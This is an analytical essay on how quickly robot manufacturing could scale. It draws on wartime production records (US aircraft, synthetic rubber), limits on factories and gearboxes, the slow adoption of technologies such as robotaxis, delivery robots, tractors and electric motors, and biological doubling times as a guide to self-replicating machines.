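Denain and Rivière count five kinds of robot. The doubling times below come from the trend between 2022 and 2025, and the last column gives them as yearly multipliers (one year's output divided by the previous year's).

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
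| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.1 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3 |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably an anomaly, because doubling output is easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and today's sales for research and publicity are a poor guide to later demand. They trust the quadruped trend more because those robots already do useful work. Chinese makers also sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, an American rival, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are a mature product, but their growth sped up again in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

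The study estimates that if these trends continued to 2031, the world would make about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots a year. The drone and wheeled-robot figures are much higher than the doubling times imply. Doubling every 33 months would bring drone output to about 73 million, and doubling every 42 months would bring wheeled-robot output to about 108 million.

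### Six sudden jumps in demand

For each historical case, Denain and Rivière give the yearly multiplier before and after the shock. Dividing the later multiplier by the earlier one gives the acceleration.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
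| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Their headline range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers "the most comparable cases", leaving out the highest acceleration, for synthetic rubber, and the lowest, for FPV drones (small drones that a pilot steers by watching a camera feed). Leaving out rubber is reasonable, since an industry that barely exists can grow at almost any rate. The drone figure of 1.32, or 32% annual growth, is puzzling because FPV makers grew much faster than that during the war, from craft workshops to over two million drones a year. The figure may include other kinds of drone.

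Quadruped output has a doubling time of 10 months, which gives a yearly multiplier of 2^(12/10), or 2.3. Applying the range raises this to 3.2 at the low end (2.3 × 1.4) and 5.1 at the high end (2.3 × 2.2). Output that grows by a factor of m each year doubles every 12 / log₂(m) months, so quadruped output would double every 7.1 months at the low end and every 5.1 months at the high end. Denain and Rivière give 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

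The high end looks doubtful, because none of the six industries, not even synthetic rubber, reached a multiplier of 5.1. The calculation assumes a shock speeds up every industry by the same factor, but an industry already growing quickly has probably used up some of the easy ways to expand. American tank production is the only case where output was already more than doubling each year, and its acceleration of 1.7 would give quadrupeds a doubling time of six months.

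For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, a yearly multiplier of 2.5. Three years of growth at 1.4 to 2.2 times that multiplier would bring output to between 9 and 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of cases. It would be 5 million with the FPV drone acceleration and 320 million with the rubber acceleration.

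### How America built its aircraft industry

American factories made 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. Before the war, an order for fifty planes counted as large, and skilled mechanics built each plane from the floor up, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

The chapter's figures for fighters suggest that 2.8 is too high for the wartime multiplier. Factories delivered 4,416 fighters in 1941, 10,769 in 1942, 23,988 in 1943 and 38,873 in 1944. The yearly multipliers are 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6, for an average of 2.1. Denain and Rivière may have included the jump from 1940, when output was very low. With a multiplier of 2.1, the acceleration for fighters falls from 2.2 to 1.7, and the top of the headline range falls with it. (Fighters also got heavier, so their total weight grew by a factor of 2.4 a year.)

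The expansion began well before America entered the war. Britain and France started ordering American planes in 1938, and by early 1941 their orders had roughly quadrupled America's capacity to make aircraft engines. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, estimates that this early expansion brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, but money alone didn't get the new factories started. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Manufacturers objected to a cap on their profits and feared that a short emergency would leave them with plants nobody needed. Congress gave in to the manufacturers in October, and the government eventually provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

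When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production through the first year of the war relied on older plants that had already expanded. On average, a new assembly plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane and 31 months to reach full operation. Even enlarging a working plant took about 21 months.

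Car makers were reluctant to help at first because their sales were the best since 1929, and aircraft makers didn't want the competition. The car companies said only 10 to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. But the government stopped passenger-car production at the end of January 1942, and by June, 66% of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work.

Converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long as building an aircraft-engine factory from scratch, roughly 23 months, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new plant took to build. Ford had trouble applying car-making methods to bombers at Willow Run, its huge new plant in Michigan. The plant delivered its first bombers in September 1942, but a year later it was so far behind that army officials suggested a government takeover. Production peaked at 428 bombers a month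 in August 1944.

As manufacturers overcame one shortage, they ran into another. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942. Martin's Omaha plant had half its tools on the date it was supposed to be fully equipped. The next major shortage was aluminium, which lasted until the summer of 1943. The workforce grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943, but so many people left that in 1942 firms had to hire 2,100 workers for every 1,000 they gained. Assembly lines let firms use unskilled labour, but experienced managers and engineers were much harder to find.

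With practice, workers at Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labour needed for each B-17 bomber from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later. But *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) reports that in manufacturing as a whole, output per unit of labour and capital fell during the war. It attributes this mainly to firms switching from goods they knew how to make to unfamiliar ones. A car maker that started making humanoid robots would probably have the same trouble at first.

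The rush to deliver planes also led to a shortage of spare parts. By the summer of 1941, the army was taking apart about a fifth of its new planes to repair others. If robot makers neglected spares too, production figures would overstate how many robots were working.

### The synthetic rubber programme

By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber. The government built a synthetic rubber industry of 51 plants for about $700 million. Output of the main type rose from about 3,700 tons in 1942 to 182,000 in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. Growth was very uneven, at 49-fold in 1943 and 3.7-fold in 1944, which the average multiplier of 4.65 doesn't show.

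Butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use, was the hardest ingredient to obtain. Field blames much of the delay on Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies. The oil company Standard Oil of New Jersey was planning a programme by November 1940, but Jones cancelled it the following February because he didn't want to spend public money on expensive plants without an "extraordinary emergency". Construction hadn't begun on any butadiene plant when Pearl Harbor was attacked, and the first one wasn't finished until April 1943.

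The planners also relied on an untested process for making butadiene from petroleum. Advocates of making it from alcohol pointed out that factories in Russia, Poland and Germany had done so for years. In April 1942 the programme still depended almost entirely on petroleum, supposedly because alcohol was scarce. According to the U.S. Senate's study of the programme, *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), officials under pressure from Congress then discovered that the country could make 540 million gallons of alcohol a year instead of 280 million.

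The change of plan made a large difference. All three big alcohol-based plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum-based plants didn't start until 1944. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol-based plants had supplied three-quarters of all the butadiene. Better planning could therefore have sped up the expansion considerably, though robot makers may not plan any better.

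### Factories and gearboxes

For their second estimate, Denain and Rivière look at what would limit robot production, starting with factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The often-quoted figure of 168 days fits this if it means working days. They think robot makers with unlimited money could open a factory in China in 6 to 9 months, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although refitting a car plant might take only 6 to 10 months.

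These times are much shorter than the wartime ones, but trial production can come long before full output. The American aircraft plants took an average of 13 months to get from their first acceptable plane to full operation.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. American aircraft makers added more space than that between 1940 and 1943. But the estimate assumes that each square foot yields 0.09 humanoids a year, a figure based on an Agility Robotics factory that now makes 150 to 500 a year. Agility aims to make 10,000 a year there, and Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target. At the factory's current output, making ten million humanoids a year would take at least twelve times as much space.

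Floor space is also a problem for a much more optimistic forecast. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that manufacturers could make a billion humanoids a year within five years by converting existing factories, especially car plants, because the two industries would process a similar weight of material. But car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, nearly the same as the estimate for humanoids. If space is the limit, converting every car plant would yield about one humanoid for each vehicle the world now makes, or under 100 million a year.

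Most robot parts are plentiful. Suppliers make 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the 2025 output, but it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid.

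IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* suggests a smaller limit of about 125,000 humanoids. Customers installed about 500,000 industrial robots in 2023, and the article assumes that a humanoid needs about as many components as four industrial arms. Better hands could reduce either limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like this could at least triple the number of reducers per robot.

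They expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think a shock could multiply it by 10 to 30. Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need less precision and no clean rooms. Still, to grow 10 to 30 times in three years, output would have to multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which would match or exceed the average growth of American fighter production from 1941 to 1944.

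If the shock comes at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which are simpler to make, is 8 to 15 million. Drone makers depend less on specialised factories and could reach 100 to 200 million fairly easily.

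The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical cases mainly because building factories and expanding the supply of parts takes time. The historical estimate assumes three full years of faster growth, but robot makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. If output stayed at 200,000 that year and then grew at the accelerated rates for two years, it would reach 2.5 to 6 million, which would explain most of the difference.

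The "clearly achievable" figure is also quite cautious. If output kept doubling every nine months, the rate the study assumes before the shock, it would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030. By contrast, the number of robots in Binder's model reaches tens of millions within a few years, which would require production near or above the top of the study's range.

### How well wartime production fits robots

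Wartime production is good evidence of how fast well-funded robot makers could expand, because they would also need new factories, machine tools, parts and trained people. The biggest difference is that wartime governments could force other industries to give up materials and equipment. Robot makers would have to outbid other buyers for them, although demand for robots that could replace human labour might be larger than any wartime order.

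The six cases come from only two wars, so they are far from independent. Some also relied on outside help. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the United States sent Soviet factories thousands of machine tools and millions of tons of raw materials. Robot makers in one country could also import equipment, but the world as a whole couldn't.

The growth rate also depends on the country. From 1939 to 1944, military aircraft production grew by an average factor of 2.1 per year in the United States, 1.4 in Germany and Japan, and 1.3 in Britain, based on the totals in *The Production Record*. The other three countries had at least as much reason to hurry, but they started with higher output and had fewer resources to spare. Robot makers would also start small, which makes the American case more relevant, but it is still the most favourable of the four.

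The comparison also assumes that buyers would want millions of robots. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer at Agility Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that demand is a bigger problem than production. A robot that could do most manual jobs would solve the demand problem.

People did the work in all six cases, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would also run a robot boom. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots, because they expect this to matter only after many capable robots are at work. The wartime cases can therefore help us estimate how long it would take to go from thousands of robots to millions, but not how soon industry could reach closure. American aircraft makers expanded enormously without becoming less dependent on people, and their workforce peaked at about 20 times its size at the start of 1940.

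## How long did earlier machines take from working prototype to general use?

Wartime factories had a customer who would take everything they made. Most new machines have spread more slowly because buyers had to judge them reliable, affordable and worth reorganizing their work for. Electric motors, farm tractors and industrial robot arms took roughly 25 to 60 years to go from a first working version to wide use. Self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots are not yet in wide use.

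| Machine | First working version | First paid use | Wide use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1873 | About 1883 | About 1920, with half of factory power | Plants needed a new layout |
| Farm tractors | 1892 | About 1902 | About 1950, on nearly half of American farms | Cheap labour and horses, limited early models |
| Industrial arms | 1959 | 1961 | 1980s in car plants, still thin elsewhere | Cost, programming, redesign |
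| Self-driving cars | 1987 | 2018 | Not yet | Rare failures, regulation |
| Sidewalk robots | About 2015 | 2018 | Not yet | Cost, repair, cheap couriers |

These intervals depend on what counts as "working". The car that drove itself down a motorway in 1987 could not have replaced a taxi driver, and engineers spent most of the next forty years working toward one that could. Lee's 10 to 20 years start from a fully capable prototype, so only the later part of each history is comparable.

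### Rare failures on the road

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls attending a talk about the 1987 car, which drove near Munich. He thinks people began to see such cars as practical only after a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Waymo, Google's sister company, began charging for rides in 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020.

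Car and technology executives had expected much more by then. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists twenty forecasts they had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. Lee says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. Getting there meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

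Waymo is now growing quickly. It had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 4,000 in October 2026, so its fleet has been doubling about once a year. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling every six months. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. (Brooks puts 4,000 cars in San Francisco alone, but that is the whole fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on a Bloomberg estimate of just over 1,200 there.)

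Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Growth has been slower in California, its largest market. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But the third quarter as a whole was 3% below the second, and cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. One possible reason is that Waymo is adding cars faster than it is finding riders.

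By Lee's standard, the count for self-driving cars probably starts in about 2020. Six years later there were 4,000 Waymos. Reaching 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures for robots, would take another 14.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen in 2041, 21 years after the start. At the pace Waymo plans for 2027, it would happen in early 2034. Nobody expects Waymo to build 100 million cars, but a slow start followed by yearly doubling would take about 20 years, so Lee's estimate doesn't require robots to spread unusually slowly.

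The cars still need human help. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. This figure, from the regulator, is far below the common belief, passed on by Brooks, that the cars need help every few miles, though it may leave out requests that didn't involve a stop. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

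Rare failures are harder to handle when many happen at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. An automated industry that kept a few people for emergencies would have the same problem, since it would need enough of them to handle its worst day.

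Regulators can also take back permission. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after three of the company's cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026). It had resumed them only at the end of July, after a pause of more than two months.

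Most of this would be less of a problem in a factory. A robot there can stop without blocking a street, its owner can keep the public out, and a mistake usually damages a part rather than killing someone. Mines, building sites and power lines are more like roads. Rare failures would therefore delay automation less in factories than they did in taxis, but they would still require people, so production would not be self-sufficient.

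### Robots against cheap labour

Safety explains little of the delay for sidewalk robots, since Starship's weigh about 35 kg and travel at walking pace. The company was founded in 2014 and had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 at the end of 2025, according to Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, a Swedish summary of an Economist article. The fleet therefore doubled every 20 months on average. The company says human interventions per kilometre fell by about 87% over the same period. Even so, its fleet grew more slowly than Waymo's has recently.

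Lee says he can't tell exactly why delivery robots haven't spread faster, but he suspects a mixture of unreliability, repair work and thin profit margins. Brooks counts at least three people in every delivery: one to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble. Starship Technologies (2026) now claims that its robots are cheaper than human couriers. If that became true only recently, cost could explain much of the delay.

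The company is also leaving the market that impressed Lee. King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reports that it is pulling out of more than 60 American campuses and moving 1,200 robots to cities. It had over 3,000 robots in June 2026 and wants 12,000 by 2027, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*. To reach 12,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to double its fleet every nine months, about twice as fast as it has so far.

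Groceries are a clearer case of people undercutting machines. The American supermarket chain Kroger announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses and expand its work with delivery companies that use gig workers. The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026) explains that such warehouses need expensive equipment and a steady flow of orders to pay for it. Planning one can take three years, so a poor forecast of demand is costly. Similar warehouses seem to do better in Britain, where customers live closer together.

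Farm tractors had to compete with horses as well as people. John Froelich built a working petrol tractor in Iowa in 1892, and the Hart-Parr company was selling petrol tractors about ten years later. Fewer than one American farm in twenty had a tractor in 1920, and fewer than one in four had one in 1940. Early tractors could pull a plough, but most couldn't work between rows of growing crops until general-purpose models appeared in the 1920s. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that the delay can be explained without assuming farmers were stubborn or ill-informed. In their account, it made sense to wait because tractors kept getting better and labour stayed cheap until farm wages rose sharply in the 1940s.

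Cheap labour would probably delay capable robots much less. Even if AI put so many office workers out of a job that wages fell from $30 an hour to $3, Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous work. That would still be an excellent investment if the robot lasted several years. If it cost ten times as much or broke down constantly, the farmers' reasons for waiting would apply again.

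### Workplaces built for older machines

General Motors began using the first industrial robot arm, Unimate, at a New Jersey plant in 1961 to lift hot metal castings out of a machine. Its maker, Unimation, didn't turn a profit until 1975. The International Federation of Robotics puts the number of industrial robots in use worldwide at about 3,000 in 1973 and 4.66 million in 2024, which works out to an average of one doubling every 4.8 years. In 2023, factories still had about one robot for every sixty workers.

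Robot arms were strong and precise early on. But an ordinary arm repeats a programmed movement, so somebody has to write the program, build fixtures that hold every part in the same place, and put up a safety fence. This work can cost more than the arm, and much of it has to be redone when the product changes. A workshop that made fifty brackets at a time could not spread the cost the way a car maker could over hundreds of thousands of identical cars. Durability was a smaller obstacle. Brooks mentions an arm made by his former company that ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before its owner shut it down in 2025.

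A robot that could see a part, pick it up from wherever it lay and follow spoken instructions would avoid most of these costs, so the slow spread of robot arms is weak evidence about robots with human abilities. It is better evidence about the specialised machines that Lee expects to dominate, because somebody would still have to arrange the work around them.

Electric motors are the best-known case of a technology that brought large gains only after workplaces changed. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when each machine had its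 own motor. Owners could then use lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

The economic historian Paul David uses the slow spread of electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s, and David statistically attributes about half of that acceleration to the spread of motors. Factories had waited partly because it didn't pay to scrap old buildings and shafts that still worked.

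How long this kind of delay lasts depends on how fast industry is growing. Suppose that old-style plants wear out at a rate δ, that total capacity grows at a rate g, and that every new plant uses the new design. After t years, old plants make up a share of

e^(−(g + δ)t)

of the total. With growth of 3% a year and wear of 4%, old plants fall to half the total in 10 years and to a tenth in 33. If capacity doubled every year (g = 0.69), they would fall to half in 11 months and to a tenth in just over three years.

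This is only partly reassuring, because industry can't double every year until it has used existing plants to build the first new ones. The first doubling could therefore be delayed much as electrification was, though later ones would largely avoid that delay. Engineers also needed years to learn how to lay out an electric factory. AI systems could share such lessons immediately, but somebody would first have to learn them by building a few poorly designed automated factories.

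### Have adoption lags become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships and tractors to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

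This is evidence against assuming that robots will take as long as tractors, but we can't extend the trend very far, because a straight line would soon predict negative adoption lags. The comparison is also biased toward short lags for recent inventions, since nobody can yet have observed a sixty-year lag for something invented in 1990, although the statistical method is meant to allow for late adopters.

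The lag also ends when a country starts using a technology, which may be long before most people there have it. Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that lags in poor and rich countries have converged, while the gap in how intensively they use each technology has widened. Intensity matters more for self-sustaining production, because a country with a few automated mines has adopted the technology in Comin and Hobijn's sense but still depends on miners.

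### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has tested the slow view more openly than most. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and he promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In his latest grading, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 correct ahead of time, which left 19 open.

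He has done far better than the executives. He said driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025, and in 2025 Waymo served five. Many of his wrong predictions were too optimistic. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of American sales as early as 2027, for example, but their share was under 8.5% in 2025. He also expected a robot that could help elderly people wash and get out of bed no earlier than 2028, and he now thinks it is much further off.

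The record is less impressive than it looks, though. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is right if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster can do well by choosing late dates. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens early, and one of his arguably has failed. He predicted that no major American city would have driverless taxis that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco by 2024 that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as a miss because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where he asks.

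Yet he allows remote help when he grades another prediction, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. If he applied this looser definition to both predictions, his 2032 date would probably be eight years too late. Waymo had 15 markets by December 2026, so the 50-city prediction looks safe if we count markets. It looks less safe if we count cities, because the Phoenix market alone includes several of the 100 largest.

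Brooks has also predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in America, and he wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By 11 November, Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,297, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). The register lists cars that a company may run without a driver, but not how many are carrying passengers or have a safety monitor aboard, so it is too early to call him wrong.

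Brooks thinks that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies that reshape the economy need over 50 years of use at scale. He cites Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example from his own research, an idea that took thirty years to start becoming practical. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. Comin and Hobijn's results support the reader, at least on how soon a technology arrives.

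Brooks admits one large surprise, the growth in total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket from 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026. He puts this growth at 38% a year, which he calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate the total doubles every 2.2 years, which is slower than Waymo's fleet and much slower than wartime aircraft production. He also notes that Germany fired 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War, and accepts that a war can speed up deployment. His timescales of decades are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary commerce, but a poor one to an industry in an arms race.

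### Reasons to expect a shorter interval

Generative AI has spread faster than Brooks's rule for software would suggest. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 2024) found that about 39% of working-age American adults were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and personal computers about 20% after three. Somebody still has to build and install robots, so this shows only that buyers are willing and that a capable robot's software could spread almost at once to robots already in use.

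The companies that would automate first are also unusually keen to do so. AI companies already believe in their own products, whereas farmers had to be persuaded that tractors worked. Cotra expects a shortage of chips to push AI companies to automate chip plants. Lee asks whether a chip plant would run much faster without its workers. If it wouldn't, the owner would save only the workers' wages, and the incentive to automate would be weaker than the chip shortage suggests. The incentive would be stronger if a lack of skilled people is preventing companies from building more plants, because automation would then let them build more.

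Binder is right that a few years of slow adoption matter little in a forecast that starts today. If the arrival date of AGI has a standard deviation of 15 years and the time robots take to spread has an independent one of 5, the total is √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 years. Removing all doubt about how fast robots spread would only narrow it to 15. But in a forecast that starts when the robots work, only the 5-year uncertainty remains.

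## What do living things show about how fast machines could copy themselves?

People built every tractor, robot arm and self-driving car, so their history can't show how fast machines would multiply without people. Living things are the only things known to copy themselves from raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first automated factories to double in about a year. They use living things to estimate that, long after that, industry's doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks.

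### How fast organisms multiply

Bacteria copy themselves the fastest. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 17 minutes in ideal conditions, according to Gresham College (2023). *Vibrio natriegens* grows about twice as quickly, according to The Climate Biotech Podcast's *Enabling Tools for Non-Model Organisms with Henry Lee*. Forethought excludes bacteria because they may be too simple to build complex machines, and looks at animals with brains instead.

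A fruit fly kept at 29°C takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, or one doubling every 1.2 days. This assumes that every egg survives, but the result hardly depends on it. If each female produces b surviving daughters a day from the age of seven days, and we ignore deaths among adults, a population growing steadily at a rate r satisfies

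r = b·e^(−7r).

This is the construction-lag equation again, with the time flies take to mature as the lag. For b = 50, r is 0.63 a day and the population doubles in 1.1 days. If nine-tenths of the young die, it still doubles in 1.9 days, because most of the time is spent waiting for flies to mature.

Rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar took this figure from an Indian school textbook, but it is plausible. The same equation gives a doubling time of just over four weeks if a female has her first litter at 11 weeks and then averages one surviving daughter a week.

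| Organism | Rough mass | Doubling time in good conditions | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | A trillionth of a gram | 17 minutes | Rich broth |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | 1 milligram | A day or two | Sunlight, carbon dioxide, water, dissolved minerals |
| Fruit fly | 1 milligram | 1–2 days | Yeast and sugar |
| Rat | 300 grams | 6 weeks | Grain and scraps |

No organism keeps up these rates for long. If a single *E. coli* cell and its descendants divided every 17 minutes, they would weigh about 30 million tonnes after a day, but they would run out of food long before that. In the sea, viruses burst many photosynthetic bacteria almost as soon as the bacteria divide, as the geneticist George Church describes in Edge's *Church Speaks*.

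A fruit fly shows that a doubling time of about a day is achievable, but not that a shorter one is impossible, so it is misleading for Forethought to call days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, makes the more careful claim in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that biological systems show the ceiling on replication speed is much higher than anything industry has reached.

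### Why small things copy faster

A small cell has more surface area per gram for absorbing nutrients than a large one, just as a small version of Moore's seashore machine would have had more surface area per gram for collecting sunlight.

Smaller machines can also finish each movement sooner. Freitas and Merkle explain that a small robot arm can move as many metres per second as a large one, while the distances it covers shrink in proportion to its length. An arm half as long therefore finishes each movement in half the time. If every process worked this way, replication time would be proportional to a machine's length, or to the cube root of its mass.

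Freitas and Merkle describe a design by J. Storrs Hall that follows the same rule. In it, small assembly units feed parts to larger ones. Adding a stage twice the size of the last makes the system eight times as heavy. But the new stage draws on only four copies of the stage below, so output rises fourfold and the system takes twice as long to produce its own mass.

Living things slow down a little less with size than the cube-root rule predicts. A rat weighs about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as much as an *E. coli* cell and takes about 3,600 times as long to double, which is close to the fourth root of the difference in mass. If we extended that trend to 100 tonnes, the mass of NASA's lunar factory, the doubling time would be nearly three years, compared with eight under the cube-root rule.

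Neither number is reliable, because Davidson and Hadshar chose animals that breed fast. If people followed the trend for their weight, their population would double in under six months, but even the fastest-growing human populations take about twenty years. People are also the only animals that have built an industrial economy. Still, the trend suggests that doubling in days would require very small machines, and the size that matters is that of the whole network that copies itself, including its power stations.

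### A machine shop in a one-metre cube

Engineer Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* applies the scaling argument to ordinary metalworking. It describes an "Autofac", a 50 kg metal shed about a metre across, full of robot arms and machine tools. AI in a distant data centre would run it. People would supply steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would build a copy of itself next door.

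He starts with a full-size machine shop, which weighs 6,250 kg. Using the price of its machines, he subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as labour. This gives about a year for one machinist to build another shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Feynman then makes three adjustments:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

The factor of one-fifth comes from shrinking every machine to a fifth of its normal length. A small cutter moving at the usual speed takes a shaving a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so it removes metal at 1/25 of the usual rate. But a part at this scale contains 1/125 as much metal, so the job takes a fifth of the time. The factor of one-quarter comes from running around the clock instead of about 40 hours a week, and the factor of two allows for robots being clumsier than a machinist. Without the shrinking, the shop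 would take six months.

Several parts of the system don't shrink well:

- Electric motors take up more of the machine as everything else gets smaller.
- Ovens lose heat faster because they have more surface for their volume.
- Steelmaking has the same problem on a larger scale. Feynman guesses that a mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough steel for about 100 Autofacs.
- Chips and camera sensors need factories of their own, and the Autofac can't make them.

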